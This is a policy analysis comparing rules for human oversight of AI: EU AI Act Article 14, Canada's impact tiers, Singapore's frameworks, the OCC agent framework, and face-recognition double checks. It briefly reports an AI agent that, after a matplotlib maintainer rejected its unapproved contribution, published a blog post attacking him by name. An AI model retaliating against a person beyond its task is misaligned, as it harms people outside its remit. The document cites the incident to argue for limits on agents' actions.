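Article 14 requires the provider to identify oversight measures that suit the context of use before the system goes on the market. This is awkward because the provider may not have any customers yet. The Act partly solves this by letting the provider define the context and design for the deployer it expects. A system's "intended purpose" includes the specific conditions of use that the provider describes, and Article 9 refers to the "presumable context".

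Suppose the provider of the credit-screening system assumes that a trained officer with no other duties will spend 20 minutes on each refusal. The credit union employs such officers. The online lender gives the job to someone who also answers customers' calls and whose bonus depends on how quickly she clears the queue. The provider could not have known this, and the lender may not know how many more errors a hurried officer will miss, since that depends on the interface and the kinds of mistakes the system makes. Each therefore has only part of the information needed to judge whether the oversight is adequate.

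The instructions for use connect the two. If they require an officer to review every refusal, the online lender breaches Article 26 by reviewing 300 out of 3,000. If they call for review "where appropriate", the lender can claim to have followed them. The provider has a commercial reason to prefer the vaguer wording, because a product that requires 1,000 hours of staff work a year is harder to sell. An authority could reply that such an instruction doesn't identify an oversight measure. That seems the better reading of paragraph 3, but no court has confirmed it.

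Providers also get some information back, because deployers must monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents, and providers must collect data on how their systems perform after sale. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must publish guidance on the provider's monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. This feedback helps providers improve later versions of a system, but it does less for the first applicants. It also depends on the lender noticing that its officer misses errors, which a lender with poor oversight is unlikely to do.

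The gap narrows if the deployer becomes a provider. Under Article 25 this happens, for instance, when an organisation uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs. The organisation must then meet Article 14's requirements for a context it knows well, but it may know little about the underlying system. The Omnibus therefore requires the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Suppliers of general-purpose systems will be tempted to include that statement in their terms routinely.

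### "Effectively", "commensurate", "as appropriate and proportionate"

Paragraph 2 partly clarifies what "effectively" means, since oversight that reduces no risk cannot be effective. An officer who reverses 20 of 200 wrongful refusals reduces the risk, and one who reverses 150 reduces it much more, but Article 14 does not specify whether 20 is enough. It also does not specify how to count the sound decisions that an overseer wrongly overturns.

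*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) found that the draft Act addressed the competence of overseers but offered little guidance on how to achieve effective oversight and left developers' obligations underdefined. The usual defence of this vagueness is that, under EU product law, legislators deliberately state only the essential requirements and leave the detail to technical standards, which experts can update without a new law. This defence is fair for product design but less convincing for the deployer's staffing and incentives, which product standards don't normally cover.

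Article 14 requires oversight to be commensurate with a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The two lenders use the same system for the same purpose on similar applicants, so they should need roughly the same oversight, whatever risk tolerance each has chosen. A lender cannot justify lighter oversight by saying that it competes on price, because that is not one of the three factors. This improves on a framework under which both lenders pass.

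The test does not specify how much oversight a given level of risk or autonomy requires, however, and its variables can conflict. For an insulin pump that adjusts a patient's dose every few minutes, risk and autonomy are both high, which suggests a lot of oversight. But the patient may be asleep and the doctor at home, so nobody can approve each dose. Commensurate oversight therefore has to mean something other than more frequent human decisions, perhaps alarms that wake the patient and a doctor who regularly reviews the pump's records.

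The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the five abilities in paragraph 4. On a narrow reading, overseers must always have all five, and only the degree can vary. On a wider reading, a provider may leave out an ability that serves no purpose in the case at hand. The words "as appropriate" seem to allow the wider reading. It is also unclear what the abilities must be proportionate to. If the provider's costs count, a small firm could argue for a cheaper interface than a large firm would have to build, even though the people affected face the same risk. A provider could also count a moderate risk twice, first to justify modest measures under paragraph 3 and then to trim the abilities under paragraph 4.

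### Which risks count

In *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the German technical association VDE reads "risks" in paragraph 3 as inherent risks. On this reading, the provider decides how much oversight a system needs before taking any safeguards into account. Paragraph 2 gives some support to the opposite reading, because it directs oversight especially at risks that remain after the other requirements are applied.

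Whether oversight must match the inherent risk or the remaining risk can make a large difference. Suppose the credit-screening system would wrongly refuse 200 applicants a year, and the provider adds an automatic check for incomplete files that cuts the number to 80. The lender still needs oversight fit for 200 wrongful refusals if the inherent risk counts, but only for 80 if the remaining risk does. An officer who spends 20 minutes on each refusal and catches three in four of the errors would now spend about sixteen hours per error caught, up from under seven, and a lender could reasonably ask whether that time is well spent.

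VDE's more cautious reading prevents a provider from reducing its oversight duty by counting its own safeguards before anyone has tested them, which matters because safeguards can fail. But this reading fits the text less well and gives providers less reason to invest in safer systems. A workable compromise would be to count a safeguard only once the provider has evidence that it works under realistic conditions.

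Neither reading allows the provider to count human oversight itself when deciding how much oversight the system needs. The Commission takes the same view of classification in its draft guidelines of May 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, the guidelines explain that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose or area of use and so does not affect whether it is high-risk. Oversight is a condition of compliance for systems already classified as high-risk. This avoids the circular reasoning that is possible under the OCC's framework for bank examiners. The exemptions in Article 6(3) are a separate matter.

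### The Spanish guideline

The most detailed official advice on Article 14 so far is a non-binding guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). The agency developed it through its pilot "sandbox", in which companies try out compliance with the Act alongside the authorities. The guideline goes through the article paragraph by paragraph and applies it to two invented cases: a public office that grants aid to families and a smart insulin pump.

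AESIA's main guidance on how much oversight to require is a preference for human-in-the-loop oversight. It says that in high-risk uses a person usually needs to validate each action, even when there are very many. It does not particularly recommend human-on-the-loop oversight, which it defines as human review after a fully automated action, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse. In the aid example, an official reviews each of the system's proposals and sets the amount for each family. This is sensible because the decisions matter a great deal and are not urgent.

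The insulin pump fits less well. In AESIA's version, a doctor validates each dose before the patient refills the pump and takes it. This would be safe for a slow device, but it would defeat the purpose of a pump that responds to blood sugar within minutes. A strong preference for prior approval also makes perfunctory approval more likely when volumes are high. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but it contains no preference for prior approval and no requirement that people approve everything the system does.

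AESIA is more useful on automation bias. It suggests a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds and the deployer uses before release and in training. The system deliberately gives some wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right dose. The deployer then reviews the responses, though AESIA doesn't set a pass mark. AESIA would restrict the mode to test environments, because a planted error in real use could cause harm. People tend to be more careful in a test than at work, so the results probably overstate how many errors they would catch. Still, a doctor who misses half the planted errors in a test is unlikely to do better at work.

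The guideline also has the system record the action it proposed and the action the person finally took. This would produce the override data that NIST only suggests may be useful. AESIA asks for 32 items of documentation, including the deployer's explanation of the level of autonomy it has chosen and the procedure that goes with it.

AESIA's approach to the gap between provider and deployer in effect reverses the order of events. The deployer first determines the level of autonomy and states its requirements, the provider builds the technical mechanisms, and the deployer then checks the requirements through acceptance tests. A ministry that commissions its own system could work this way, but a small lender that buys a finished product with several hundred other customers would have to choose from whatever the provider had built.

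### Standards and guidelines from Brussels

Harmonised standards are meant to supply most of the missing detail. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and its *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the topics. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, but only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

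CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of the standard EN 18229 that went out for comment in May 2026, gives oversight its own part, part 3. AESIA and VDE both direct readers to part 1, which was going to cover logging, transparency and oversight together but now covers only logging. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. A separate draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went out for comment in May.

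The headings of the oversight draft suggest how a provider would decide which measures are commensurate. The provider identifies risk scenarios, considers the reaction timeframe, and then selects and documents measures. The draft sorts these measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. One clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and another covers overload and conflict.

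Reaction time is a promising starting point because Article 14 names risk, autonomy and context without relating them, and the time available for a useful intervention depends on all three. A lender can correct a wrongful refusal the next day with little harm to the applicant, so retrospective review may work if it happens soon enough. A pump that is about to deliver too much insulin needs an alarm. None of the standard's three categories is prior approval of each output, which AESIA usually recommends for high-risk uses, so a provider could follow the standard and still depart from the Spanish guideline.

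The draft also addresses several gaps in Article 14. It covers testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it, which partly answers Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism. It also has clauses on conditions, documentation and limits on residual risk for measures that the deployer carries out. Such limits could stop a provider from leaving its most serious risks to its customers' staff. But DIN describes the document as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so a lender's bonus scheme would still be mostly up to the lender.

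Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius foresaw in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would take place in standardisation. This is a problem because the acceptable number of wrongful refusals is a question about people's rights, and standards committees consist largely of technical experts and industry representatives. Harmonised standards are legally voluntary, and a provider may show compliance in another way, but few providers will give up the presumption of compliance that comes with following them.

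The Commission will also issue guidelines. Under the amended Article 96, these must cover Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the provider's design duty and the deployer's duty to assign competent people. They need not cover the fundamental rights assessment in Article 27. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) announced that guidelines on these requirements would follow. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The meaning of "commensurate" may therefore stay uncertain for years after Article 14 begins to apply.

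### When Article 14 applies

The Act originally set Article 14 to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The Omnibus moved both dates because the standards were late and many national authorities were not ready.

| Kind of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
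|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, now in Annex I, Section B | Not directly; equivalent rules are due by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

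The exemption for older systems covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting Article 14. The lenders that use them are exempt from Article 26 as well. This gives a provider with a nearly finished product a good reason to launch it in November 2027. For most software the advantage will fade as providers redesign their systems, but a hospital may keep the same device for a decade. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, which is true only if these systems are excluded.

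In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) regards the reform as a missed opportunity. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are more cosmetic than real, and that the EU has mainly given itself more time. This criticism is largely right for Article 14, since the Omnibus postponed an unclear text without clarifying it. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the delay allows time for standards and guidance to arrive without lowering the level of protection. The extra time will have been useful to providers if the oversight standard is ready well before December 2027, but if it is late again, they will face the same three undefined terms as before.

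The Omnibus could limit how Article 14 applies to products in Section A of Annex I. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing law on these products already gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15. A maker of medical devices could therefore follow medical device law on some points of oversight and the AI Act on others.

For machinery, the Commission now has to write AI requirements into the EU's separate Machinery Regulation, and these must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. The trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They describe a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes.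 The driver gets no warning, and nobody can later establish why the system failed. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The requirements for other Annex I products don't apply until August 2028 either, so the delay alone does not put forklift drivers at a disadvantage. Their protection depends on what the Commission writes into the Machinery Regulation, particularly whether drivers will have any way of knowing that the brake has stopped detecting people.

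## Oversight set by risk tier: Canada, Singapore and US bank supervision

Tier systems specify in advance how much human involvement each level of risk requires, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act leaves open. An organisation answers fixed questions about a use, the answers place the use in a class, and each class has a list of duties. The EU AI Act puts a system that triages emergency patients in the same class as one that sorts CVs, and distinguishes between them by requiring oversight "commensurate" with the risk. Canada's federal government has four classes and states for each whether a person must make the decision.

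### From 106 questions to four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the rules for Canadian departments. It covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one. An administrative decision is one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on a disability benefit. Before a system goes into production, the department has to assess it and publish the result. The May 2026 version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Answers to the risk questions add points in six areas.

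| Risk area | Examples of what it covers | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, clients from disadvantaged groups | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who developed it | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its output, whether it keeps learning | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 8 |
| Impact | Rights, health, income, how long effects last | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, bias | 55 |
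| Total | | 169 |

The total is the raw impact score, and its percentage of the maximum determines the level. Up to 25 per cent is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50 per cent is Level II (moderate), up to 75 per cent is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high). Mitigation is scored separately, out of 77 points. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of these points, it deducts 15 per cent from its raw score; otherwise there is no deduction.

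Suppose a department plans to automate decisions on a disability benefit, and the system scores 95 risk points, or 56 per cent, which places it in Level III. If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to about 81, or 48 per cent, and the system drops to Level II, whereas 61 mitigation points would leave it in Level III.

Because the score is a sum of points, a single catastrophic possibility counts for less than it would if the worst answer set the level. Data can contribute slightly more points than impact, and a system with full marks for impact and decision but none elsewhere would score only 36 per cent, which is Level II. Yet the directive describes the levels by how serious and how reversible the effects are, and says that Level IV decisions often have irreversible and perpetual effects. In practice, a system with grave effects will pick up points in other areas,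 because it probably uses personal data and serves vulnerable people.

The treatment of missing answers is harder to defend. The Secretariat tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since departments get no credit for safeguards they can't confirm, but for risk questions it means that a lack of information lowers the level. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design, when they know least, and again before production. The second round should correct many of these answers, but not those the department still can't give, perhaps because a supplier won't disclose the details of its algorithm.

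### What each level demands of people

The directive's 2023 text attaches the following duties to the levels.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may decide | The system alone | The system alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff took them |
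| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

At Levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points where people intervene before the final decision. The directive has changed since 2023. For instance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments approve an assessment as well as complete and publish it. The 2026 questionnaire page still describes human involvement as increasing with the level.

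In the 2023 text, the required human involvement increased all at once between Levels II and III. Up to Level II, a decision could go out without an official seeing the case, but from Level III an official had to decide every case. With 61 mitigation points, the department with the disability benefit would therefore need officers to decide every application, and with 62 it would need none. The same applies to any department with a raw score from 87 to 99 points, which can earn the deduction that lowers it to Level II through good records on data quality, privacy and procedural fairness. Those safeguards are worthwhile, but they are a poor substitute for an officer who might notice that a medical report refers to the wrong patient.

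Some human oversight remains after the drop to Level II. At every level, the department must monitor outcomes on a schedule and give clients whatever recourse the law allows, so an official may notice a run of wrongful refusals or reverse one on appeal. Both happen after the refusal, which may be late for someone waiting for a disability payment.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the directive covers partial automation, including cases where an officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid it by keeping an officer in the process. The training duties at Levels III and IV would give the officer the knowledge to review a recommendation, but the 2023 text does not specify how long she must spend on each file, so she may not have time to use that knowledge.

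### Singapore's two axes

Singapore's 2020 Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, uses two questions, compared with Canada's 106. A company rates the severity and probability of harm to a person from a wrong decision, each as high or low. The resulting matrix has four cells, filled here with invented examples.

| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
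| High severity | A drug-dosing aid that is almost always right | A tumour detector that often misses tumours |
| Low severity | A shop's product recommendations | A chatbot that often misquotes opening hours |

The company then chooses one of three degrees of human involvement: a human in the loop, a human "over the loop" (usually called "on the loop") who supervises and can take control, or no human in the loop. The matrix guides this choice but does not assign a degree of involvement to each cell. The company also considers whether the harm is reversible and whether involving a person is feasible.

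Nobody needs to approve product recommendations, and a radiologist should check the results of a detector that often misses tumours, if a hospital uses it at all. The dosing aid is a harder case. The severity of a dosing error suggests that a nurse should approve every dose, but a nurse who sees a thousand correct doses for each wrong one will find it hard to stay alert, and an alarm for unusual doses might protect patients better. Multiplying severity by probability to get a single score would hide this difference between the dosing aid and the chatbot, so keeping the two axes separate is an advantage.

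The rating also depends on whether "probability" means the chance of harm per decision or across all decisions. A lender whose system gets 2 per cent of decisions wrong might call that low, but over 10,000 applications it comes to 200 wrong decisions, and harm to somebody is nearly certain. A company that rates the chance per decision and ignores volume will tend to end up in the low-probability column.

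### Checkpoints and limits for agents

One rating per use works less well for an AI agent, because an agent's steps differ so much in risk. An agent that handles a loan might read bank statements, query a credit bureau, draft a letter, change the customer's record and send the money. To address this, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information launched a second framework, for agents, at Davos on 22 January 2026. It builds on the 2020 framework, according to the ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Like the 2020 framework, it is guidance, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) reports that it addresses every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore.

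Singapore's framework has four parts: assess and limit the risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and enable end users to take responsibility. The assessment covers the agent's links to other systems, the sensitivity of its data, its autonomy and possible cascading effects, according to JD Supra's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The organisation then restricts what the agent may do by itself and which tools and data it can reach. Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos* (2026) reports that humans oversee agents through approval checkpoints.

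A checkpoint requires a person to approve particular steps. The loan agent could read statements and draft letters unattended but wait for an officer's approval before it sends money. This focuses the officer's attention on steps where an error is expensive and hard to undo. However, checkpoints are more vulnerable than approval of a single output to errors made in earlier steps. If the agent misread a salary in its first step, the officer at the payment checkpoint sees a consistent file built on the wrong figure. Such cascading effects, which are on Singapore's list, suggest placing some checkpoints early, at steps on which a lot depends, as well as at the end.

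Unlike checkpoints, limits on tools protect people even if nobody is paying attention. For example, an agent without access to the payment system cannot send money to the wrong account. When an agent has no legitimate reason to be able to cause a severe harm, a limit is clearly better than a checkpoint.

A February 2026 profile from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, extends NIST's four functions to AI agents and makes autonomy the main variable. According to Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, the profile's Map function calls for control in proportion to autonomy, and its Govern function requires policies that specify in advance which actions an agent may take autonomously. They compared how six open-source software organisations handle contributions made with AI, and found that only two, LLVM and matplotlib, had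 set the scope of autonomous action in advance.

An incident from the same month shows why an agent's scope matters as well as its autonomy. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting library, without human approval. A maintainer closed the proposal under the project's ban on autonomous agents, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. The agent was low-risk judged by its task, since maintainers can easily reject bad code. The harm came from an action outside that task, against someone who had never chosen to use the agent. An assessment of the code it submitted would have missed this risk, but a list of permitted actions would have excluded the blog post if the agent's operator had enforced it.

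### How OCC would have examiners classify a use

The overarching principle of the OCC's non-binding framework of 4 November 2026 is that controls could intensify as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Greater consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and more resilience.

Technical sophistication is a poor guide to these consequences. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions, which could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. A bank that set oversight by sophistication would watch the drafting model closely and neglect the agent that can move money. The example also suggests that "AI governance" should not be limited to large language models, as it often is.

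The framework has sixteen components, followed by a tiering methodology and tier definitions that are only illustrative, so a bank can draw its tiers differently. For the classification component, Morrison Foerster lists factors that could matter. Several concern the stakes (the consequence of the decision, its reversibility, and its effect on customers and finances), and others concern how much the bank delegates to the system (its autonomy, the scope of its permissions, and its interdependencies). The rest are data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change.

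The OCC uses "human in the loop" in the strict sense that most writers now prefer. For the OCC, a human on the loop actively monitors the system and has both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. The requirement of practical ability excludes, for example, an employee who may halt a payment agent but only sees its payments in a report the next morning.

The amount of human involvement may depend on consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume, among other factors. High volume multiplies the harm from a recurring error, which argues for more oversight, but it also makes approving each action less realistic. An agent that initiates 40 payments a day can wait for an employee to approve each one. At 40,000 payments a day, even eight seconds per payment would add up to 89 hours of review, or about eleven people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Manita and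 Amari found that none of the AI governance frameworks they examined addressed reviewers' workload, whereas OCC at least includes volume among its factors.

At such volumes a bank has to rely on monitoring, which the framework suggests may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Rare events are easy to neglect, but an agent that performs very well on average could still send a $5 million payment to the wrong company.

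### When oversight lowers the class that sets the oversight

The principle behind the OCC's tiers is circular. A use's class is supposed to indicate how much human oversight the use needs, but the degree of oversight may also affect the class, presumably by lowering it.

Suppose a bank has an employee approve every payment that its AI agent proposes. She stops nearly all the wrong ones, so the bank puts the agent in its lowest risk class. That class requires only a weekly check of a sample of payments, so the bank gives her other work. Wrong payments can now go through without anyone reviewing them first, so the agent belongs in the highest class, which requires approval of every payment. A bank that correctly reclassified the agent after each change would keep moving it between the two classes. A less careful bank would classify the agent once, while the employee was still approving payments,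 and leave it in the lowest class with only the weekly check.

A bank that followed the OCC's suggestion to reassess after a material change would catch this if it counted the loss of a reviewer as material. The detailed component on classification may also help. In Morrison Foerster's summary, it bases the class on the consequences of failure and the transfer of agency, and doesn't list human oversight. An examiner would do well to prefer that version, although a bank could still rate the transfer of agency as low by arguing that an employee approves everything.

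Classifying by inherent risk avoids this circularity. The bank rates the agent as if nobody were overseeing it, which puts it in the highest class, where an employee must approve every payment. Approval reduces the residual risk, which the bank compares with its tolerance, but doesn't change the agent's class. If the bank then reassigns the employee, it fails to meet the approval requirement, which still applies.

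Canada largely works this way. The Secretariat states that carrying out the measures a level requires "does not alter the impact level", and that only a new assessment with updated information can change it. The 15 per cent deduction is a partial exception. Systems earn mitigation points for, among other things, the process by which clients can contest a decision, which usually involves a person reviewing the case. A system could therefore reach Level II partly because people review its decisions afterwards, and the 2023 text would then let it make those decisions without prior human review. The 15 per cent cap limits this effect, but it could matter for systems that score close to the line between Levels II and III.

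The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also avoid this circularity, because human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class. According to Data Protection Report, however, the kind of involvement may help a provider claim an exemption under Article 6(3), for example by showing that the system only performs a preparatory task or improves work that a person has already finished.

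The distinction is defensible. Software that proposes refusing an application influences the decision, even if an officer checks the proposal as a safeguard. Correcting the grammar of the refusal letter after the officer has decided has no such influence, even if nobody supervises the software. Systems that summarise the applicant's file for the officer fall in between, because a summary is preparatory work but may determine the outcome if it leaves out, for example, the applicant's second income.

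Classifying agents by inherent risk also has drawbacks. A bank that has never run an agent unattended has to guess what would happen if it did. Having better reviewers also doesn't reduce the requirements the bank must meet, so it has less reason to improve them beyond what the risk class demands. These drawbacks seem acceptable, because under the alternative a safeguard could move an agent into a lower class that no longer requires that safeguard.

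### Expected harm in three factors

A formula from Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, makes the separation between a system's risk and its oversight precise. For each decision:

**Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]**

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm, given the level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of harm when it occurs. Better models reduce P(F), and human oversight reduces P(H | F, A).

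The derivation assumes that harm requires a failure and that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails, but neither is always true. A correct fraud alert can lead to harm if the bank freezes the account of someone who needs to pay for medicine. Srivastava and Sah note that banks might test a highly automated system more rigorously, in which case automation would affect the failure rate. Developers might also test a system less if they expect a reviewer to catch what they miss.

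If we also assume that a failed output always causes harm when someone or something acts on it, the middle factor equals the probability that a failed output takes effect. An organisation can estimate this probability by planting known errors in a test and counting how many get through, much as AESIA recommends for doctors.

Inherent risk is then the probability of failure times the severity, because if nobody intervenes, every failure takes effect and the middle factor is 1. A bank can assign the tier from probability and severity, then use the tier to decide how far oversight must reduce the middle factor.

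Invented figures can illustrate OCC's two examples. The payment agent fails once in 1,000 payments, nobody checks it, and each failure costs $20,000, so the expected loss is $20 per payment. The drafting model fails once in 20 drafts, but an employee reads the drafts and misses only one failure in ten. Each missed failure costs $500, so the expected loss is $2.50 per draft. The simple payment agent is therefore eight times as risky. If the employee stopped reading the drafts, however, the expected loss would rise to $25 per draft, and the drafting model would become the riskier of the two. A bank that rated the model as harmless because it "only drafts" would be crediting the model with safety that comes from the employee's review.

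Srivastava and Sah measure automation by scoring a system on who has authority to decide, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people detect its failures. They take the highest of the three scores as the overall level, so one high score is enough to make the whole arrangement highly automated. For example, the authority of an approver who has eight seconds per file suggests a score of 0.5, but if she hardly ever detects an error, the arrangement is close to full automation.

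The paper's main example is Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, after new software reactivated old code. The paper estimates that kill switches and human approval of abnormal orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, and that better testing would have cut it to $45 million. These figures are not evidence that oversight works, because the paper assumes the effect of each measure, infers the probability of failure from a single disaster, and uses the automation level of 0.9 directly as the probability that a failure causes harm. The formula is still useful for organising an estimate if the user gets the middle factor from observation.

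### Ten thousand loan decisions

The middle factor depends on both how many decisions people review and which ones. For example, a lender's system might make 10,000 loan decisions a year and wrongly approve or refuse 2 per cent of applicants. The lender could have officers review every decision, or only the 10 per cent that look most doubtful, if it can identify those, for instance from the system's own confidence scores. Each review would take six minutes under either plan.

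| | Full review | Targeted review |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours a year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors among the reviewed decisions | 200 | 140 |
| Share of those errors caught | 50% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 100 | 112 |
| Errors left | 100 | 88 |
| Chance that an error takes effect | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Targeted review leaves fewer errors than full review for a tenth of the work, assuming that the doubtful tenth contains 70 per cent of the errors and that officers catch 80 per cent of the errors in the smaller pile but only 50 per cent in the larger one. If the doubtful tenth contained less than 62.5 per cent of the errors, full review would leave fewer. Targeted review would leave 130 errors if officers caught 50 per cent in both piles, while full review would leave only 40 if they caught 80 per cent in both.

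Officers would probably catch a somewhat larger share of errors under targeted review. One file in seven contains an error, compared with one in 50 under full review, and people who rarely find anything tend to stop looking. An officer with a tenth of the files is also less tired. The lender would have to measure whether these effects are large enough to raise the catch rate from 50 to 80 per cent. The saving in hours is much more certain. Even at a 50 per cent catch rate, targeted review finds seven errors in every ten hours, compared with one under full review.

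The table leaves out the errors that officers introduce. If they wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the sound decisions they see, full review creates 98 new errors and ends the year with 198, hardly better than no review. Targeted review creates about nine and ends with 97. These new errors can outweigh the difference in catch rates, but they get little attention in rules based on the idea that more review is safer.

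Targeted review could still be the worse choice if some errors do more harm than others. The table gives all errors equal weight, but the system was confident about the 60 errors outside the doubtful tenth. These might fall mainly on applicants with an unusual history, such as recent immigrants, whom the system misjudges in the same way each time. Nobody would look at their files under targeted review, and the low total would hide the fact that one group bore most of the harm.

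Canada's 2023 text requires a person to make every final decision at Levels III and IV, which commits an organisation to full review. Full review can reduce errors, and it also supports the directive's aim of procedural fairness, since a person who loses a benefit may reasonably want an official to have considered the case. A tier that instead set a limit on residual errors would allow targeted review, but the organisation would then need some check on the 9,000 decisions that nobody reads. Reviewing a random sample of 300 would take 30 hours and find about two errors, which is enough to reveal a large increase but far too few to show who is being harmed.

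## Human involvement fixed by rule

Canadian departments have some influence over whether an official must decide each case, because their questionnaire answers set the level that determines this duty. Other rules skip the assessment and specify what people must do in every decision of a given class, however accurate the system is. The EU has a rule of this kind for face recognition and an older one for automated decisions about individuals. The United Kingdom and California have recently written their own versions of the older rule. The US military's directive on autonomous weapons sets a looser requirement, although many people believe it contains a fixed rule of this kind.

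### Two people for each match

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act forbids deployers from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover passport gates and similar systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

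Suppose a football stadium checks its visitors against a list of banned fans. Over a season, the system raises 180 correct alerts and 100 false ones. A guard who compares the pictures wrongly confirms one false alert in five and wrongly rejects one correct alert in twenty. With one guard, the stadium turns away 20 innocent visitors and 171 banned fans. With two guards who judge independently and must both agree, it turns away 4 innocent visitors and 162 banned fans. Adding the second guard means that 16 fewer innocent visitors are turned away, but nine more banned fans get in.

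These figures depend heavily on the guards judging separately. If the second guard can see the first one's verdict and accepts 60 per cent of her wrong confirmations, the stadium turns away 12 innocent visitors instead of 4. Even guards who never confer may make the same mistake, because a man who closely resembles a banned fan will resemble him to both of them.

Under a recital of the Act, automatic log entries could be enough to show that both checks took place, and Article 12 requires the logs to identify the people who made them. An inspector can therefore count the checks but can't tell from the names alone whether the second guard already knew the first one's answer. A provider could easily solve this by hiding each guard's answer until both have answered.

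The rule in Article 14(5) does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police and border authorities are probably among the main users of this technology. A false match can also do more harm when they use it than at a stadium, since it may lead to an arrest or a refused entry. Where the exception applies, Article 14(5) requires no other safeguard. Two checks may well be impractical for an officer who is alone at a railway station with a suspect about to board a train. That would justify letting her act first and having a colleague check the match within the hour, but it hardly justifies exempting an asylum office that has weeks to decide.

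Other articles of the Act partly offset this exemption by prohibiting law enforcement authorities from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on such a system's output. An exempt police force therefore needs more than a match to make that decision, though one officer's confirmation might be enough.

### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

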